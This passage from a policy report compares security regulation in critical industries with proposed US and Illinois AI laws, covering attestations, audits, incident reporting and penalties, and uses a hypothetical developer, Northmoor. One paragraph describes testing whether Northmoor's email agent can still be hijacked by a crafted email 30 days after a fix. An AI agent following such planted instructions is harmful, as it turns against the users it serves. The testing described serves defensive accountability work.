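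A software bill of materials, which lists a product's software components, is useful when someone finds a flaw in one of them. The owners of the 24 compromised firewalls may not have known that the devices contained PHP, and with a complete list they could have found out within minutes. But lists are often incomplete, and two tools can produce different ones from the same program. For *An Empirical Study on Software Bill of Materials*, Xia, Bi and colleagues (2023) interviewed 17 practitioners and surveyed another 65. They found that many components came without a list and that the tools for using the lists were immature.

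A deeper problem with the attestation form was that companies reported on their own internal practices, and buyers could not check the answers by examining the product. In January 2025, President Biden ordered federal officials to start verifying attestations, but President Trump removed that requirement in June. In January 2026, the White House budget office withdrew the general requirement to collect the forms, which it considered burdensome and unproven. Each agency may now decide whether to ask for an attestation or an ingredient list.

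The word "unproven" was fair, since nobody had shown that the forms made software safer. But the government cancelled the checks before they could produce evidence either way, so we can learn more from the episode about unchecked attestations than about checked ones.

### Europe's 24-hour warning

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes further than the British rules. Its main duties for makers of hardware and software begin in December 2027. They include keeping a list of each product's software components, handling reports of flaws and supplying updates, normally for at least five years. The reporting duty has an earlier start date, 11 September 2026.

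A maker that learns that attackers are actively exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency. Unlike the American state laws on AI, the Act requires these reports even if nobody has been injured. Web services sold on their own mostly fall outside the Act, so it would probably not cover Northmoor's email agent unless the company sold it as part of an app or device.

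By early December the duty had been in force for less than three months, too short a time to measure its effect on repair times. The PHP attacks came within the first six weeks. If a firewall maker had learned in October that intruders were using the flaws against its products, it would have had one day to warn the authorities. Because the reports are confidential, outsiders will learn how well the duty works only if officials publish totals and response times.

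### Claims that outsiders can check about AI

The more successful rules are specific and easy to check. A publication deadline sets a date for one identifiable flaw, and anyone with the software can see whether a patch arrived. Britain's password rule is almost as easy to check. By contrast, the American attestation covered general practices that buyers could not observe. An ingredient list is specific, but checking it takes skill, and it helps only if the buyer uses it.

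Applied to statements an AI developer might make, the same test gives mixed results.

| Northmoor's statement | Is it specific? | Can an outsider check it? | Does it set a time limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We protect our weights in line with industry practice" | No | No | No |
| "From 1 March, nobody can copy the weights without a colleague's approval" | Yes | Only with access to the systems | Yes |
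| "We reply to reports of flaws within five working days" | Yes | Yes, by sending one | Yes |
| "We repair reported attacks on our agent within 30 days" | Mostly | Yes, by repeating the attack | Yes |
| "We will keep repairing this model until the end of 2028" | Yes | Yes, by reporting attacks | Yes |

Manipulation of agents suits the software approach best. A researcher could send Northmoor an email that hijacks its agent, wait 30 days, try again and publish both results. Deciding what counts as a repair is difficult because Northmoor might have blocked only the exact wording of the first email. The researcher should therefore also try variations, with a set number of attempts, as in any other test of an agent.

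How well a company protects its model weights is much harder to see from outside. Customers cannot tell how many Northmoor engineers can copy the weights, and a researcher who tried to find out might break the law. Northmoor could authorise such attempts and publish the rules, but the dispute between Cathedral and Anthropic over a bug-hunting programme shows how easily the two sides can disagree about what the rules permit.

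Preferring requirements that are easy to check also carries a risk. Banning shared passwords stops crude attacks but would do little to stop a foreign intelligence service. If AI laws covered only what outsiders can observe, developers could comply by answering vulnerability reports promptly while leaving the weights exposed. A legislature can at least require developers to make statements about weight security that someone with access could prove false, such as "Forty people can copy the weights today, and no more than ten will be able to after 1 June." California's S.B. 53 does not require statements this specific.

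## Audits and penalties in critical industries and in AI law

If Northmoor states that ten people can copy its weights, only someone with access to its systems can find out that the true number is 40. American regulators have faced the same problem for decades with hospitals, defence suppliers and power companies. Their experience shows how often companies overstate their compliance and how checks and penalties can fail.

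### What auditors found after years of self-assessment

The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, covers more than a million health care providers, insurers and related organisations. In the law's early years, according to Mitch and colleagues, the Department of Health and Human Services relied mainly on these organisations to assess their own security. It rarely audited them except after a complaint or a breach. When it began auditing a sample on its own initiative, it found that noncompliance was widespread and that many organisations lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. In the 2016 and 2017 audits, only 14% of the health care organisations it checked were substantially meeting their duty to analyse the risks to those records, a duty that had applied for more than ten years.

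The audits were shallow. In 2024 the department's inspector general reported that they had covered only eight of HIPAA's 180 requirements, and that none of the eight concerned physical safeguards, such as locks, or technical ones, such as login systems. The department's investigative staff also shrank by 30% between 2010 and 2023, to just 60 at one point, while breaches and complaints rose sharply.

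The Pentagon also let suppliers that hold sensitive but unclassified information attest that they met its cybersecurity requirements. In 2019 its inspector general audited a sample of these suppliers and found that they had not consistently put the required controls in place. The failings included not requiring a second login factor and handling known software flaws poorly. The Pentagon then designed a certification scheme under which many suppliers must pass an independent assessment to win contracts. It published the final rule for the scheme in October 2024.

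An attestation is more trustworthy if a false one carries a large financial penalty and insiders have a reason to expose it. In 2022 the rocket engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle allegations that it had misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity requirements in federal contracts. A former employee had brought the case under a law that rewards people who report fraud against the government, and received $2.6 million of the settlement.

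### Checks that miss the problem

Independent checks can also give false assurance. Under the payment card industry's standard, many online shops need regular scans by an outside company. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), cited by Mitch and colleagues, built a test shop with 35 flaws that they could switch on and off, and hired six scanning services to examine it. None of the six fully followed the industry's scanning guidelines, and they issued certificates while serious flaws remained. The researchers then scanned 1,203 real shopping sites with their own tool and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them from certification. Shops choose and pay for their scanners, and a shop that only wants a certificate has little reason to pay for a stricter scan.

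Government inspectors in the chemical programme visited plants and helped each one write a suitable security plan. The cybersecurity guidance behind those plans dated from 2009, so a plant could satisfy its inspector with defences designed for that year's attacks. The visits still had some value. CISA, which ran the programme, said that more than a third of inspections found at least one security gap. The inspections stopped in 2023 when Congress let the statute expire, even though more than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of a high-risk plant.

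### The electricity grid

The electric grid is the best American example of voluntary security rules becoming compulsory. On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees while the local utility's operators were unaware that their alarm system had failed. The outage spread within hours and cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The two governments investigated and found that companies had broken several of the voluntary standards written by NERC, the industry's reliability body. They recommended compulsory standards with penalties, and Congress authorized them in 2005. The first standards became enforceable in 2007, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved compulsory cybersecurity standards in 2008.

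The law allows penalties of about $1 million per violation per day, and this limit rises with inflation. Actual penalties have been far lower. NERC and its regional bodies let utilities correct most minor violations without a fine. In 2018 a utility agreed to pay $2.7 million after a contractor left more than 30,000 records about the utility's equipment exposed on the internet for 70 days. In January 2019 NERC announced a $10 million penalty, then its largest for cybersecurity, for 127 violations, 13 of which it classed as serious.

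The $10 million penalty averaged about $79,000 per violation. If each violation had lasted only one day, the legal maximum would have been at least $127 million. News reports identified the company as Duke Energy, whose 2018 revenue of about $24.5 billion averaged $10 million in less than four hours. The company also had to improve its security, which may have cost it more than the fine. Mitch and colleagues found that most regulators elsewhere show similar restraint, using penalties to get problems fixed and reserving severe ones for serious, repeated or wilful violations.

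Outsiders can no longer follow these cases. NERC used to publish its cybersecurity penalty notices with the utility's name removed, though freedom of information requests sometimes revealed it. In August 2019 the staffs of FERC and NERC proposed publishing the name, the standards broken and the penalty amount, but not the technical details. Many utilities objected that this would help attackers choose targets. In September 2020 the two staffs abandoned the proposal and decided to keep the entire filings confidential.

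The utilities' concern was a reasonable argument for delaying publication until a weakness was fixed, but a poor one for permanent secrecy. FERC still publishes general lessons from its audits, but the public cannot see whether fines have grown or whether one utility keeps breaking the same rule. Other regulators are more open. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission posts violations and fines on its website, and the health department publishes a list, nicknamed the "wall of shame", of breaches that affect more than 500 people.

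### Incident reports from critical infrastructure

In March 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). It requires companies in sectors such as energy, water and finance to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. These duties start only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 that would cover about 316,000 organisations, and industry groups objected that it covered too many organisations and duplicated other reporting duties. CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 to finalise the rule and set a new target of May 2026. Even if it meets that target, the first compulsory reports would come more than four years after the Act passed.

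AI legislation could face a similar delay. The FRONTIER Act would give a newly created Under Secretary only 180 days to write the minimum requirements for frameworks and the licensing rules for verifiers.

CIRCIA also defines an incident better than the state AI laws do. Under the proposed rule, a substantial loss of confidentiality is enough, whether or not anybody is hurt. A large AI developer might fall under the rule as part of the information technology sector, and would then have to report a theft of model weights that California's S.B. 53 lets it keep secret. However, enforcement is mild. The Act sets no fine for missing the reporting deadline. If a company does not report, CISA can request the information, then issue a subpoena, and then ask the Justice Department to take the company to court.

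### What the comparison can and cannot establish

Mitch and colleagues could not draw firm conclusions about which regime produces the best security, because little public data exists on how secure the regulated organisations are. Grid filings, for example, are confidential. The regimes also arose in different political conditions and protect different things, so a feature that works for payment cards may fail at a nuclear plant.

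The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that companies comply less when no independent party checks them. In health care and defence, auditors compared what organisations had said with what they had done and found a large gap. This comparison needs no data on break-ins, but it does not show how much safer the organisations would have been if they had complied. The card scanners also show that a bad check may add little to self-assessment.

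### Two checks in the FRONTIER Act

Critics of the first state AI laws want independent checks for this reason. The law firm Akerman notes that neither California nor New York yet has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that without outside verification, officials may enforce S.B. 53 only in fairly egregious cases. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) describes a draft of S.B. 53 that would have required yearly audits from 2030, to allow time for enough AI auditors to become available, but the final law omitted this requirement.

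The FRONTIER Act, the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, contains two separate checks. In the first, every large frontier developer would hire an outside auditor once a year to determine whether it had complied with its own framework. Suppose Northmoor promises in its framework that only authorised staff can access the weights. If the auditor finds that 40 engineers can copy them and all 40 are authorised, it would conclude that Northmoor has kept its promise.

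If Northmoor promises in its framework that a colleague will approve every copy, an auditor might check the records of 200 copies and find that six had no approval. In the audit report, the auditor must describe and explain any material deviation from the framework and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls and describe the audit methods and any conflicts of interest. Northmoor then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted version of the report.

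The second check concerns whether the promises are good enough. It falls to the licensed verifiers that only the very largest developers would have to hire. The verifier would report at least every six months, to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously. If Northmoor were large enough to need one, the process might run as follows:

1. On 1 March the verifier reports that unrestricted copying by 40 engineers is a material weakness, and recommends a two-person rule.
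2. By 15 March Northmoor tells the verifier what it has done or intends to do.
3. Within another seven days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether that response is adequate.
4. By 31 March Northmoor sends the Under Secretary a summary of the findings with the verifier's opinion, and publishes a redacted version of the report.

The bill does not clearly require Northmoor to adopt the two-person rule. Its penalties apply to a developer that fails to respond, withholds access or misrepresents the facts, but not to one that openly rejects the advice. The Under Secretary's regulations could make some corrections compulsory. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development or use, but most weak security would fall well short of an imminent catastrophic risk.

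The verifier's standard is also unusual for a security check because protection is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very useful model could therefore pass with weaker protection than a less useful one that would be equally dangerous if stolen.

Under one provision, a verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended a sufficient remedy. This should make verifiers more candid, because reporting a problem would be safer for them than overlooking it.

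### Illinois's yearly audit

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028, a year after the law takes effect. The duty to publish a framework begins on the same day.

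The audit in the Illinois law resembles the first of the two federal checks, and nobody has to judge whether the developer's promises are adequate. But the Illinois auditor checks compliance with the whole section on frameworks and transparency, including the ban on misleading statements, while the FRONTIER Act's compliance auditor checks only whether the developer followed its framework. The duty to report incidents is in another section of the Illinois law, so the auditor need not check whether the developer has concealed an incident.

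Illinois can accept compliance with a federal rule in place of its own only if the federal rule also requires independent audits that cover incident reporting. Davis Wright Tremaine identifies this condition as an addition to the California and New York model.

The auditor's access may be the larger weakness. Illinois entitles the auditor to all "materials reasonably necessary" for the job, while the FRONTIER Act adds records, personnel and systems. An Illinois developer might hand over its access policy but refuse to let the auditor log in and count who can copy the weights. The auditor could argue that the count was necessary, but the statute does not settle whether it is.

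Employees are a second source of information, as the Aerojet case shows. Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and to give monthly updates to the person who made the report. But the law protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer with other duties who notices a forgotten copy of the weights may not be covered.

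### How deeply an auditor looks

Neither the Illinois law nor the FRONTIER Act specifies how thorough an audit must be. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels that would fill that gap. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What the auditor could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months | One system from outside, and some internal documents | Differences between documents and practice, and anything deliberately concealed | $300,000 to $600,000 |
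| 2 | Several months | Security documents, incident records, decision records and interviews with staff | Problems in places the auditor did not sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | Any system, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Everything, with tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has yet thought of | Several million dollars a year |

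An auditor at level 1 relies heavily on what the company says, as the health department did in HIPAA's early years. At level 2, the auditor draws conclusions mainly from direct evidence. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first level 1 audits. In January 2026, they thought level 2 could be ready by the middle of the year, and the top two levels in 2027 at the earliest, if companies and governments invested heavily.

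A yearly level 1 audit might satisfy the Illinois law, because the law refers only to generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, and few yet exist for frontier AI. If Northmoor's documents show that 40 engineers can copy the weights, the auditor would probably find this. The auditor would probably miss a forgotten copy on an old server. A level 2 auditor could miss it too, because the server might not be in the sample.

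Brundage and colleagues describe several ways in which an audit can be wrong about a company even if its findings about what it examined are correct. For example, an auditor might test a well-protected public product and never examine the poorly protected systems where the company stores its weights. They therefore want auditors to study the whole organisation. A penetration test would be a cheaper supplement. Northmoor's penetration testers found the forgotten copy on their ninth day, yet neither law expressly requires such a test as part of the compliance audit.

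### Who pays the auditor

Under both the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act, the developer chooses and pays its compliance auditor. The payment cannot depend on the findings, and neither party can have a financial interest in the other. These rules prevent bribery, but the auditor still wants to keep its client. Suppose Northmoor pays its auditor $1 million a year and would normally keep the same firm for ten years. A harsh first report puts $9 million of future fees at risk, even though the fee for that report is fixed.

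An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that it matters who chooses and pays auditors. Industrial plants there normally hired their own pollution auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran a trial of 473 plants with the state's regulator. For about half of them, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants reduced their emissions. Security audits are harder to recheck than pollution readings, so the effect might be smaller in AI. But the reform is simple, and a handful of rich developers could easily finance the fund.

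Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. At level 3 and above, someone other than the audited company would pay for the audit. They also suggest an official body to supervise auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

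The FRONTIER Act requires verifiers to demonstrate their independence from the AI industry. That will be difficult when their only customers for this work are a few of the largest AI companies. The bill also makes verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from a model they assessed, unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. Few firms would assess models without some protection from claims for billions of dollars. But this immunity would prevent victims from suing a verifier that was merely careless, so the threat of losing its licence would have to be the main deterrent to carelessness.

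### Scarce experts and guarded secrets

Auditors of weight security need to understand AI systems, data centres and the methods of foreign intelligence services, and developers pay people with that knowledge very well. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, argues that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". The state's new certification of evaluators is a start. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether the FRONTIER Act's verifiers had enough capacity and independence.

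The shortage of auditors is less serious than in health care because there are so few companies to check. Annual level 2 audits of the 12 developers whose policies METR compared would cost $12 million in total, at $1 million each. That is small for the industry, though it is more than the budget of the US government's AI centre. Waiting for the auditing profession to mature also has a drawback, since the draft Californian deadline of 2030 would have come well after the date when Anthropic thinks its models could automate the work of large research teams.

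An audit also creates a security risk, because a thief could learn from the auditor's notes where to look. Both texts therefore let developers forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on the company's premises. These precautions are sensible, but a developer could use them to slow an unwelcome inquiry. The FRONTIER Act limits this risk better for verifiers than for compliance auditors, because a developer's security rules for a verifier must be narrowly tailored and the verifier must report any material limit on its access. Without that disclosure, readers might mistake a review of selected documents for an inspection of the company.

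### What a $1 million penalty is worth

Illinois can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The FRONTIER Act sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, but counts each day that a violation continues as a separate one. A first violation lasting 30 days could therefore cost a company with annual revenue of $500 million up to 6% of that revenue under the FRONTIER Act, compared with 0.2% in Illinois.

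| Rule | Maximum penalty | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 0.2% |
| Illinois, later violation | $3 million | 0.6% |
| FRONTIER Act, violation lasting 30 days | $30 million | 6% |
| FRONTIER Act, violation lasting 90 days | $90 million | 18% |
| FRONTIER Act, violation lasting a year | $365 million | 73% |

A company with that revenue earns $1 million in about 17 and a half hours. Suppose Northmoor has promised protections that cost $25 million a year, and its managers care only about money. Under the Illinois law, breaking the promise and paying the maximum $1 million fine for a first violation would save the company $24 million, even if it were certain to be caught. The FRONTIER Act's maximum penalty is $1 million a day, so with a 20% chance of discovery, the expected maximum penalty would reach $25 million after 125 days of violation (0.2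 × 125 × $1 million). Illinois does set a daily penalty for one offence, operating without a current ownership statement on file, but the rate is only $1,000.

A fixed daily penalty still deters companies less as they grow. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, a full year of violation would cost at most 0.73% of revenue. The EU's AI Act avoids this by allowing fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the same developer, the maximum would be $1.5 billion.

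These figures are all maximums, and the grid's record suggests that regulators rarely impose fines close to the maximum. The grid's law has the same maximum as the FRONTIER Act, $1 million per violation per day, and the $10 million penalty for 127 violations was a small fraction of what the law allowed. Under the FRONTIER Act, the attorney general could also seek an injunction ordering the developer to comply, which might matter more to a rich company than a fine.

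Heavier penalties also give companies that write their own promises more reason to promise little. Faced with a possible $365 million fine, Northmoor's lawyers might delete the two-person rule from the framework. The FRONTIER Act would not require Northmoor to have a verifier, who could object that the weaker framework was inadequate, because the company's $1.5 billion in revenue over three years would be far below the Act's $5 billion threshold. Only the Under Secretary's minimum requirements could then stop Northmoor from promising too little.
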